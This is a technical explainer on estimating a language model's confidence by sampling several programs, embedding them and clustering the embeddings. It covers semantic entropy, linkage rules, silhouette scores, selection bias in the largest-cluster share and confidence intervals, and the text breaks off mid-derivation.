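# Estimating model confidence by clustering embeddings of sampled outputs when running the candidates is too expensive

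## Estimating confidence by asking a model the same thing many times

Suppose an analyst at a hospital asks a language model ten times for a database query that counts last year's readmissions. The analyst could run all ten versions and see which result is most common, but each run takes about an hour, so this would tie up the database for about ten hours. Comparing the texts of the queries is faster. A second, smaller model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and a standard algorithm sorts the lists into groups. If seven of the ten queries land in one group, the analyst takes 0.7 as the model's confidence in that version of the query. If the largest group holds only three, the confidence is 0.3, and it may be wiser to write the query by hand.

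The same procedure works for any program, query or plan that a model can write more than once. Its result is the largest-cluster share, which is the number of samples in the biggest group divided by the total number of samples.

In *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, Li, Key and Ellis (2022) use a thought experiment to show why a confidence score is useful. They imagine a system that repairs software correctly 75% of the time and otherwise produces plausible code with subtle bugs. They argue that most engineers would hesitate to use it because they couldn't tell which repairs were wrong. A usable confidence score would let the system abstain, which means returning no answer when confidence is below a threshold.

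### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The number $T$ is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at $T = 1$, 88% and 12% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% and 38% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token is chosen every time, so repeated requests produce the same text. In this method, a sample is therefore one output drawn at non-zero temperature for a fixed prompt.

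Lowering the sampling temperature makes the samples more alike, which raises the largest-cluster share, and so the confidence estimate, even though the model itself has not changed. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, chose $T = 1$ for their main experiments because it samples from the model's own probabilities without rescaling them. Other researchers have used 0.5 or 0.7, and shares from different temperatures are not directly comparable.

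Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature parameter and two others that restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. A user in the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. With such models, the share of samples that agree reflects the sampling settings the provider has fixed.

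### What token probabilities leave out

"Confidence" can mean either the probability that a model puts on an answer or the chance that the answer is right, and the two are easy to confuse. The probability is a property of the model, while the chance of being right also depends on the world. Sampling measures the probability, and the user hopes that it indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

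For the model's own probability there seems to be a more direct source than sampling. The model computes a probability for every token, and the probability of a whole text $s$ given a prompt $x$ is their product:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

One problem with multiplying token probabilities is that the product shrinks as the output gets longer. A 200-token query in which every token has a probability of 0.99 has a total probability of about 13%. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, though there is little theoretical justification for doing so.

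A more serious problem is that the product gives the probability of only one exact wording. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes two programs that differ in their text but return identical outputs, each with a probability of 30%. Their shared behaviour therefore has a probability of 60%, but a score based on single texts never rises above 30%. Code makes this problem worse because renaming a variable or replacing a loop with recursion produces a new text.

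Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, work through the same point for plain language. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all texts that share a meaning $c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Paris then stands at 0.9. The entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread, falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

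Nobody can compute that sum over every possible wording, but drawing samples and counting them gives an estimate. This requires no token probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models. But it does require a rule for deciding when two samples give the same answer, and most research on the method has tried to find one.

### From majority votes to clusters

The rule is trivial for arithmetic. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on word problems. They drew 40 solutions per question and took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning, a method they called self-consistency. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, the vote raised accuracy on a set of grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

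In the same paper, weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its solution gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than plain counting. The percentage of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. They also noted that the technique needs final answers from a fixed set. Extending it to open-ended text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

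Programs offer such a measure because they can be run. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, sampled up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed roughly 99% of them. A separate model then wrote new test inputs, and the system ran the remaining programs on them and clustered those that produced the same outputs. Submitting one program per cluster, from the largest cluster down, worked best. Clustering raised the solve rate on validation problems from 21.5% to 24.1% with 100,000 samples per problem, but made no real difference with 1,000.

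AlphaCode used cluster size only to decide what to submit. Li, Key and Ellis explained how it relates to confidence: if many sampled programs behave identically, that behaviour has a high probability under the model. They also cite a precedent from older research on automatic programming, "observational equivalence", which treats two programs as identical if they produce the same outputs on the test inputs.

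Sentences cannot be run, so Kuhn and colleagues used logic instead. Their measure, semantic entropy, puts two answers in one cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass in both directions. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes the decision, and it matched human labels on 92.7% and 95.5% of cases in two question sets. The final step adds up the probability in each cluster and computes the entropy:

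$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

The result is zero when every sample means the same thing and grows as the meanings scatter.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on a larger scale, using ten samples per question and GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. It also introduced a "discrete" variant that replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the samples, and this performed about as well as the original. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this variant cluster-assignment entropy. It is similar to the largest-cluster share but also takes the smaller clusters into account. Ten samples that split 7–3 and ten that split 7–1–1–1 have the same largest share, 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

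Both original papers on semantic entropy cluster answers by mutual entailment. Ravuri and Amarasinghe mistakenly describe the method as embedding the answers and clustering them by cosine similarity. Embedding versions came later. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposed replacing entailment with the average cosine similarity between answers, partly to save computation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) kept the entropy and replaced only the entailment step, clustering embeddings instead.

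Entailment works poorly on code. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Python, Java and SQL, the standard language for database queries. The entailment model put nearly all programs into a single cluster, regardless of what they did, and the resulting scores were mostly close to guessing. Researchers have tried several replacements. *Functional Entropy* uses an equivalence judge, a language model asked whether two programs behave the same. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs by symbolic execution, a way of analysing a program with symbols in place of concrete inputs. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) embeds the sampled programs, finds the dominant cluster and returns the program nearest its centre. This method is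 the closest of the three to the analyst's shortcut, and it resembles the vote originally used in self-consistency.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text or program so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

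$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has a length of 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of zero, so their similarity is also zero. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

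Many methods first scale every embedding to length one, as *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so an algorithm that uses distances can work with embeddings that people prefer to compare by angle.

A cluster is a group of samples treated as saying or doing the same thing. With embeddings, samples are grouped only by how close their embeddings are, and someone has to choose the threshold. The grouping also depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. Two queries may have similar topics, vocabulary and layout but return different rows.

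### Grading a confidence score

Researchers judge scores like the largest-cluster share in two ways, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Five requests to a model produced five answers, each with a share from ten samples:

| Request | Largest-cluster share | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | no |
| D | 0.5 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one. Three correct and two incorrect answers make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher share in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues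 studied, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Kabra and colleagues explain that a perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.6 gets 60 of them right. Researchers measure the gap by sorting answers into buckets by confidence. With two buckets, the lower one contains D and E. Their average confidence is 0.4 and half are correct, so the gap is 0.1. The upper bucket contains A, B and C. Their average confidence is 0.8 and two thirds are correct, so the gap is 0.13. Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bucket gives a calibration error of 0.12.

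A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every share in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But all five answers then fall in the lower bucket, where the average confidence is 0.32 and 60% of the answers are correct, so the calibration error rises to 0.28. Good ranking is enough for someone who wants to check the least certain tenth of a batch by hand, but someone who reads 0.7 as "right seven times in ten" also needs good calibration.

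### When running the candidates is not practical

Execution remains the better check where it is available. Bouchard and colleagues prefer it when good tests and a reliable environment exist, even though their method avoids it. Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that, for short benchmark problems, running the programs takes little time compared with the model calls that write them. The case for embeddings therefore has to rest on tasks other than short benchmark problems.

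The hospital query takes an hour to run, and a program that trains a model or simulates a factory may take days. Comparing ten programs on twenty inputs requires 200 runs.

In other cases, running a generated script is risky because it may delete records, send payments, change the settings of a live server or, if faulty, expose private data. The standard protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no harm, but a realistic sandbox for code that sends payments must include a copy of the payment system.

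Often the user cannot run the code. Bouchard and colleagues mention missing dependencies, unavailable sandboxes, private databases and incomplete test harnesses, the code that feeds a program inputs and collects its outputs. A fragment meant for the middle of a larger codebase may not run alone, and a plan written in prose for a repair crew has no interpreter to run it.

Running candidate programs requires inputs, even when the programs are safe to run, whereas embedding them requires only their text. If nobody has written tests, a model has to generate the inputs, which takes more calls, and those inputs may miss the cases in which the candidates differ.

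### Three premises

Getting from "seven of ten queries landed in one cluster" to "this query is probably right" takes three premises.

1. **The samples reveal how the model's probability is spread.** The discrete estimate of Farquhar and colleagues approaches the model's true distribution over meanings as the number of samples grows. With ten samples it is coarse, since the share can only move in steps of 0.1, and it describes the model at one temperature and for one wording of the prompt.

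2. **A cluster holds outputs that behave alike.** Here the embedding stands in for execution. Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that changing `<` to `<=` can reverse the outcome of every test and hardly move the embedding, while two programs with identical outputs may lie far apart. The first mistake is a false merge, which puts programs that behave differently in one cluster and can make confidence too high. The second is a false split, which scatters programs that behave the same and can make it too low. Running the queries would largely remove both mistakes, but it would not make ten samples more representative or a popular answer true.

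3. **Concentrated probability indicates a correct answer.** Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about reasoning: correct solutions agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. *CodeT* (2022), a method that checks sampled programs against sampled tests, assumes outright that wrong programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance. The assumption is reasonable for random slips. It fails for errors that a model makes consistently, which Farquhar and colleagues exclude from what semantic entropy can detect. If the model always takes "last year" to mean the past twelve months when the hospital means the calendar year, all ten queries will agree, the share will be 1.0, and the count will be wrong.

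## Turning sampled programs into vectors and clusters

The analyst's comparison of ten queries breaks down into seven steps, which work for any set of programs that a model wrote for one prompt:

1. Draw $n$ samples from the model at non-zero temperature.
2. Extract the code from each sample, leaving out explanations and formatting marks.
3. Run each program's text through an embedding model to get a vector $e_i$.
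4. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of vectors, $d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$. Ten programs make 45 pairs.
5. Sort the programs into clusters according to these distances.
6. Find the largest cluster and compute its share of the $n$ samples.
7. Average the vectors in that cluster to find its centre, or centroid. Return the program whose vector lies nearest to the centroid, together with the share.

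Samples without usable code should still count towards $n$. If three of ten outputs contain no program and the other seven agree, the share is 0.7. Dividing by seven would give 1.0 and hide the three failures.

Ontalvilla and colleagues' system, Embedding-Based Agreement, follows these steps almost exactly. It samples outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and embeds them with the pretrained model Qwen-Embedding-8B. It leaves out the share because it is designed to choose an answer. Adding the share takes one division, but some design choices that do little harm when choosing an answer can badly distort a confidence score.

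### What to embed

A model asked for a function often returns reasoning, the function, a usage example and a closing note. An embedding of the whole response reflects all of this, so identical functions look less alike than they should when their explanations differ, and shared boilerplate makes different functions look more alike.

Ontalvilla and colleagues compared embedding the full worked solution with embedding only the final answer on mathematics problems. With final answers, their method came close to an ordinary majority vote. With full solutions it did consistently worse, which they attributed to differences in wording and in the order of the reasoning. For HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, they embedded only the extracted code.

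Extracting the code removes less noise than extracting a number, because programs still differ in their comments, variable names and layout. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) describes a related problem with an entailment model, which clustered code inconsistently and may have relied on shared variable names or similar syntax. It suggests, among other remedies, normalising the structure of the code before comparing it. For embeddings too, deleting comments and running every sample through the same formatter would be a good first step that takes little compute.

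Some systems add text to each output before embedding it. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) puts the question in front of each answer, because a short answer such as "Carthage" means little alone. Programs need this context less. Because the prompt is the same for every sample, including it probably raises the similarity between every pair, so a threshold chosen with the prompt included may not suit vectors made without it.

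### Where the vectors come from

The simplest way to get vectors is to use a separate embedding model, which needs only the program's text and therefore works with any generator. The model can be built for general text or for code. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses a code model, SFR-Embedding-Code-400M, for one of the five clustering methods it compares. Larger models are not always better. Of four sentence-embedding models that Abdaljalil and colleagues tried on trivia questions, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was the fastest and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

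The generator also produces vectors, called hidden states, for each token at each of its layers. Ontalvilla and colleagues used the last token's hidden state in place of an external embedding. Selection was usually slightly less accurate, often by no more than one or two percentage points, though results on HumanEval varied more. Using hidden states avoids running a second model, but it requires access to the generator's internals, which commercial services generally do not give.

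Training a model to predict the next token doesn't directly reward it for giving equivalent answers similar hidden states. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) adds a separate training step for this. The method appends six special tokens to each finished response and averages the final-layer vectors at those positions. The added training adjusts only the embeddings of these six tokens, pulling together the vectors of responses that reach the same answer and pushing the others apart. The training data came from mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice questions, so it included no examples of equivalent programs.

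### Why the clusters need a linkage rule

Grouping programs by what they do is straightforward after running them. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs every program on the same inputs and records the outcomes, including the type of error if a program crashes. This list of outcomes is the program's execution signature, and programs with identical signatures go into the same cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so each program belongs to exactly one cluster.

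Two vectors can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If B is 18 degrees from A, and C is another 18 degrees further in the same direction, A and C are 36 degrees apart and their similarity is only 0.81. In a chain of six vectors spaced this way, the two ends are at right angles and have a similarity of about zero, although every neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.95. Someone has to choose a rule that determines whether these six belong in the same cluster.

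Agglomerative clustering, the method in both Embedding-Based Agreement and SINdex, starts with every program in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, then the next two, and so on. The linkage rule defines how close two clusters are:

- Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members.
- Complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members.
- Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each cluster.

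With a similarity threshold of 0.95, single linkage puts all six vectors in the chain into one cluster, because each has a close neighbour. The share is 1.0 even though the ends have nothing in common. Average linkage merges only pairs, which gives a share of 0.33. Complete linkage also prevents chaining, but a single unusual member can keep two otherwise similar groups apart. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose average linkage as a compromise between chaining and sensitivity to outliers, and Ontalvilla and colleagues also use it.

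Software defaults can undermine that choice. scikit-learn's *AgglomerativeClustering*, a widely used Python implementation, defaults to two clusters, Euclidean distance and a different rule called Ward linkage, which does not work with cosine distance. With the default number of clusters, it splits even ten nearly identical programs into two groups. To make the number depend on the data, the user has to turn off the fixed cluster count and supply a distance threshold.

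### Five programs and three thresholds

Suppose a model has written five programs, A to E. Their cosine similarities are 0.96 for A and B, 0.93 for A and C, 0.92 for B and C, 0.95 for D and E, and 0.88 for every other pair.

Average linkage first merges A with B at 0.96, then D with E at 0.95. The average similarity of C to A and B is (0.93 + 0.92)/2, or 0.925, so C joins them next. The groups {A, B, C} and {D, E} merge last, at 0.88. A threshold decides how many of these merges take place:

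| Similarity threshold | Clusters | Largest-cluster share | Program returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | {A, B}, {D, E}, {C} | 0.4 | Tie |
| 0.90 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 0.6 | A |
| 0.85 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 1.0 | A |

The confidence ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 even though the programs are the same in every row. A user who abstains below 0.5 would reject the answer at the strictest threshold and accept it at the other two. The choice of program is more stable, since program A is the most central member of both the three-program cluster and the five-program cluster. At 0.94, two clusters tie for largest, so the software also needs a rule for breaking ties.

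The similarity value that counts as "close" depends on the embedding model. Ontalvilla and colleagues cite earlier research showing that embeddings often occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have high similarities. A score of 0.88 might indicate near-duplicates with one model and unrelated programs with another.

### Choosing the number of clusters automatically

Ontalvilla and colleagues build the complete tree of merges, from separate programs to one cluster, and cut it where the clusters are most distinct by silhouette score, so they don't have to set a threshold. Rousseeuw (1987) introduced this score in *Silhouettes* to check whether a clustering reflects real structure in the data.

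For each item $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

A value near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means the item lies between two clusters, and a negative value suggests it is in the wrong cluster. An item alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all items.

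Take program C when the clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. Its distances to A and B are 0.07 and 0.08, so $a = 0.075$. Its distance to both D and E is 0.12, so $b = 0.12$. Its silhouette is (0.12 − 0.075)/0.12, or 0.375. Averaging over all five programs gives 0.52, the highest score of any cut:

| Clusters | Average silhouette | Largest-cluster share |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D, E} | undefined | 1.0 |
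| {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 0.19 | 0.4 |

The first row has no score because $b(i)$ is the distance to another cluster, and that row has only one. Rousseeuw states this restriction, and scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* requires at least two clusters and at most one fewer than the number of items. A system that picks the clustering with the best silhouette score can therefore never put all its samples in one cluster. With ten samples, the largest cluster's share cannot exceed 0.9, and it may be far lower.

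Shrinking every distance in the example to a tenth of its size raises the similarities to 0.996, 0.993, 0.992, 0.995 and 0.988, so the five programs are almost indistinguishable. Silhouettes depend only on ratios of distances, so every score in the table stays the same, the system still chooses two clusters and the share is still 0.6. If the five texts are identical, every distance is zero and every possible clustering scores 0, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

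The share can also be too high. Rousseeuw warns that one distant outlier can make all the other items look like a single tight cluster. Suppose that five of ten programs take one approach and four take another, with similarities of 0.99 within each group and 0.97 between the groups. The tenth program has a similarity of only 0.5 to all the others. Three clusters, one for each approach and one for the outlier, have an average silhouette of 0.60. Two clusters, one for the nine similar programs and one for the outlier, have an average of 0.86. The system therefore picks two clusters and the largest cluster's share is 0.9, although no approach has more than half of the samples.

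A confidence score therefore needs an extra rule for full agreement. One statistical approach treats a low best silhouette as a sign that there is only one cluster. *Covariance-based soft clustering of functional data based on the Wasserstein-Procrustes metric* (2022) tests for this with a trimmed average silhouette. But such a test could not distinguish the original five programs from the nearly identical ones, since both sets score 0.52. Telling them apart requires an absolute measure, such as declaring a single cluster whenever every pair's similarity exceeds 0.98, which brings back the threshold that the silhouette was meant to replace.

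These problems matter less when clustering only selects an answer. If ten equivalent programs split 6–4 between two clusters, the system still returns one of them, which is as good as the others. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, skipping the clustering and returning the sample nearest the centre of all samples worked almost as well. One explanation they offer is that the samples thin out gradually around a centre and do not form sharply separated groups. If so, selection can still work, but the size of the largest cluster depends heavily on where the algorithm draws the boundaries.

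### Other ways to find the majority

Oh and Lee look for the point where similarity drops instead of doing a full clustering. For each number $K$, they find the response with the highest average similarity to its $K$ nearest neighbours. Among the five programs this is always A (tied with B when $K = 1$). Its average is 0.96 with one neighbour, 0.945 with two, 0.923 with three and 0.913 with four. The largest drop comes with the third neighbour, so the method stops at two. This makes {A, B, C} the majority and A the answer, as with the silhouette. The rule also has the same limitation as a basis for confidence, because it always stops before a drop and so leaves at least one sample outside the majority even when all of them agree.

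Density-based clustering groups points in crowded regions and labels isolated points as noise. The default settings of the popular HDBSCAN algorithm suit this task poorly. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the default minimum cluster size is five, and the algorithm does not return a single cluster unless the user allows it. With these settings, ten samples form clusters only if they split evenly into two groups of five. If they split 7–3 or all agree, every sample is labeled as noise.

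Lowering the minimum cluster size to two and allowing a single cluster fixes the most obvious failures. The cluster's share must also be calculated over all samples, including noise points. If four programs form a cluster and six are noise, the share is 0.4, but leaving out the noise would raise it to 1. In a comparison by Abdaljalil and colleagues on trivia questions, agglomerative clustering did better than two density-based algorithms, DBSCAN and OPTICS.

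### Two systems for answers in plain language

SINdex and Cleanse, both from 2025, detect false answers to factual questions by combining clusters with embeddings, but only SINdex uses the embeddings to form the clusters.

Abdaljalil and colleagues draw ten answers at a temperature of 1, embed each one together with its question, and apply average linkage with a similarity threshold of 0.95. They then compute an entropy in which each cluster's share $p_i$ is multiplied by the average similarity of its members:

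$$\text{SINdex} = -\sum_i p'_i \log p'_i, \qquad p'_i = p_i \cdot \overline{\cos}(C_i)$$

The adjustment is meant to raise the inconsistency score when clusters are loose. Average linkage with this threshold guarantees an average similarity of at least 0.95 inside every cluster, so the adjustment is small. For ten answers in one cluster with an average similarity of 0.96, it raises the score from 0 to 0.04, as intended. But for five clusters of two answers each, with a similarity of 0.95 in each pair, it lowers the score from 1.61 to 1.58, which contradicts the paper's claim that the adjusted entropy is never below the ordinary one. The formula also gives no value for a cluster with one member, which has no pairs to average, so anyone implementing it must choose one.

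The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from standard average linkage. It takes the answers one at a time and adds each to the first cluster whose average distance is small enough. With a threshold of 0.93, the result for the five programs depends on their order. If A and B come first, C's average similarity to them is 0.925, so C is left out and the largest share is 0.4. If C and A come first, they join at 0.93, B joins them at an average of 0.94, and the largest share is 0.6. Samples arrive in random order, so the resulting confidence would be partly random. Standard agglomerative clustering compares all pairs before it merges any, which avoids this problem except when distances tie.

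*Cleanse* (Joo and Cho, 2025) forms clusters with the entailment check of Kuhn and colleagues, in which a new answer needs to match only one existing member to join a cluster. This saves comparisons but assumes that the entailment model's judgements are transitive, which is not guaranteed for a trained model. *Cleanse* uses embeddings only after clustering. It takes each answer's last-token hidden state from a middle layer of the generator, adds up the cosine similarities of all pairs within clusters and divides by the sum over all pairs.

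With the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E}, the similarities within clusters add up to 3.76 and all ten similarities add up to 9.04, so the Cleanse score is 0.42. The largest-cluster share is 0.6. The Cleanse score is lower because it is based on pairs of samples, and only four of the ten pairs lie within a cluster. Both measures equal 1 when every sample is in one cluster, but a cut-off for one is unsuitable for the other. Using Cleanse on programs would also require replacing its entailment model, because such models group code poorly.

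### Setting a threshold with executed examples

Abdaljalil and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.70 to above 0.95 and got their best results at 0.95. They caution that a fixed value may produce too many or too few clusters in other settings, and that their approach may not carry over to code. Anyone using it to cluster programs therefore needs evidence that it works on them.

The hospital analyst can choose a similarity threshold using a small set of past requests, say thirty, and a copy of the database small enough for queries to finish in seconds. For each request, the analyst samples ten queries, runs them on the copy and compares their execution signatures. This labels 45 pairs per request, or 1,350 in all, as behaving the same or differently. The analyst then clusters the embeddings at a range of thresholds and counts the false merges and false splits at each one. If a wrong count in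 a report is worse than having to write a query by hand, the analyst should give false merges more weight, which favours a higher threshold.

The analyst should check the threshold on whole requests that were not used to choose it, rather than on held-out pairs, because pairs from the same request share programs and tend to succeed or fail together. The small copy of the database must also include awkward cases, such as missing dates and repeat patients, or queries that give different results on the full database will give the same results in the test. The analyst should retune the threshold after any change to the embedding model, programming language or prompt format.

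Suppose the five programs come from one of these requests. If A, B and C behave alike when executed, and D and E behave alike, any threshold between 0.88 and 0.925 produces the correct groups. But suppose A and B differ only in the change from `<` to `<=` that Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe, and B returns a different count from A and C, which return the same one. Separating A from B then requires a threshold above 0.96, which also separates A from C, so no threshold groups all three programs correctly.

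## What the share of the largest cluster estimates

Suppose for now that the clustering is right, so that every cluster holds exactly the programs that behave alike. Seven of the analyst's ten queries do the same thing, and the share is 0.7. Another ten requests might give 0.5 or 0.9. All these shares are estimates of one probability, the chance that a fresh sample, drawn with the same model, prompt and settings, would behave like the query the analyst is about to use. Ravuri and Amarasinghe write it as

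$$C(\hat\phi) = \Pr[\Phi \equiv \hat\phi]$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the returned program, $\Phi$ is a fresh sample and $\equiv$ stands for functional equivalence, meaning that two programs return the same output for every valid input. All programs equivalent to $\hat\phi$ form its class, and $C$ is the mass of that class. The estimate is the fraction of the $n$ samples that fall in it:

$$\hat C_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\Phi_i \equiv \hat\phi]$$

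Unlike functional equivalence classes, embedding clusters depend on which programs were sampled, and one extra program can cause two clusters to merge. To give "the same class" a fixed meaning, the analyst can count a fresh sample as a match if its similarity to the returned query exceeds a set threshold. The formulas below assume a fixed rule of this kind.

### Why the largest share is too high on average

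For a class chosen before sampling, each sample independently lands in the class with probability $C$, so $\hat C_n$ is an unbiased estimate of $C$ with variance $C(1-C)/n$. When $C = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred.

The share of the largest cluster tends to overestimate the probability of its class, because the analyst picks the class after seeing that it came out largest. Suppose a model writes two classes of query, each with probability 0.5, and the analyst draws two samples. Half the time the samples match and the largest share is 1.0; otherwise it is 0.5. The expected largest share is therefore 0.75, although each class has probability 0.5.

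The error always goes in this direction. The expected value of the largest of several shares is at least as high as the largest of their expected values, which is the mass of the model's most common class. The returned class cannot have more mass than that. The size of the error depends on how close the race is:

| True masses | Expected largest share, 10 samples | Expected largest share, 100 samples |
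|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Ten classes of 0.1 each | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The bias is negligible when one class of answers is much more probable than the others. But when ten classes are equally likely and the model is sampled ten times, the largest cluster's share is on average almost three times the true probability of its class.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies it in randomized experiments, where researchers estimate the effect of the best-looking treatment from the same data they used to choose it. There too, the bias is largest with small samples and near-ties. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another brings the bias close to zero, but leaves less data for each step.

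The same remedy works for sampled programs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) chooses the candidate answer on a separate pilot sample and then counts how often it recurs in new samples. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's greedy answer, built by choosing the most likely token at every step, and measures how many of 20 random samples agree with it. This also chooses the class independently of the samples being counted, but the greedy answer may not belong to the most common class.

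Ravuri and Amarasinghe call their estimate unbiased. This is true for a program fixed in advance, but their algorithm returns a program from the largest cluster, and selecting the cluster by its size introduces a bias. The bias is usually small with their 100 samples per task. In their main results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, half the samples came from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, so the share estimates the average of the two models' masses. If one model gives a class 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the pooled share will be about 0.5, which is far from both.

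### How far off ten samples can be

Even without selection bias, ten samples leave a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat C + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat C(1-\hat C)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If eight of ten samples match, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. If 80 of 100 match, it runs from 0.71 to 0.87. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a mass as low as 0.72. All three intervals assume a class fixed in advance. For the largest cluster they are too optimistic, most of all when there is a close rival.

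The bootstrap, another common way to get an interval, does not solve this. It redraws samples with replacement from those already observed and records how much the share varies. If all ten samples agree, every redraw agrees too, and the interval has zero width. In simulations, both *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015) and *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for the largest of several probabilities contain the true value less often than they should.

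### How often a weak class passes the threshold

A user who abstains below a threshold $t$ wants to know how often a class with a mass $C$ below $t$ will reach it by luck. Let $X$ be the number of samples in the class. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{\lambda X}$ gives

$$\Pr[X \ge nt] \le e^{-\lambda n t}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}] = \left[e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - C + Ce^{\lambda})\right]^n$$

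The right-hand side is smallest when $e^{\lambda} = \frac{t(1-C)}{C(1-t)}$. Substituting this value gives the bound that Ravuri and Amarasinghe use:

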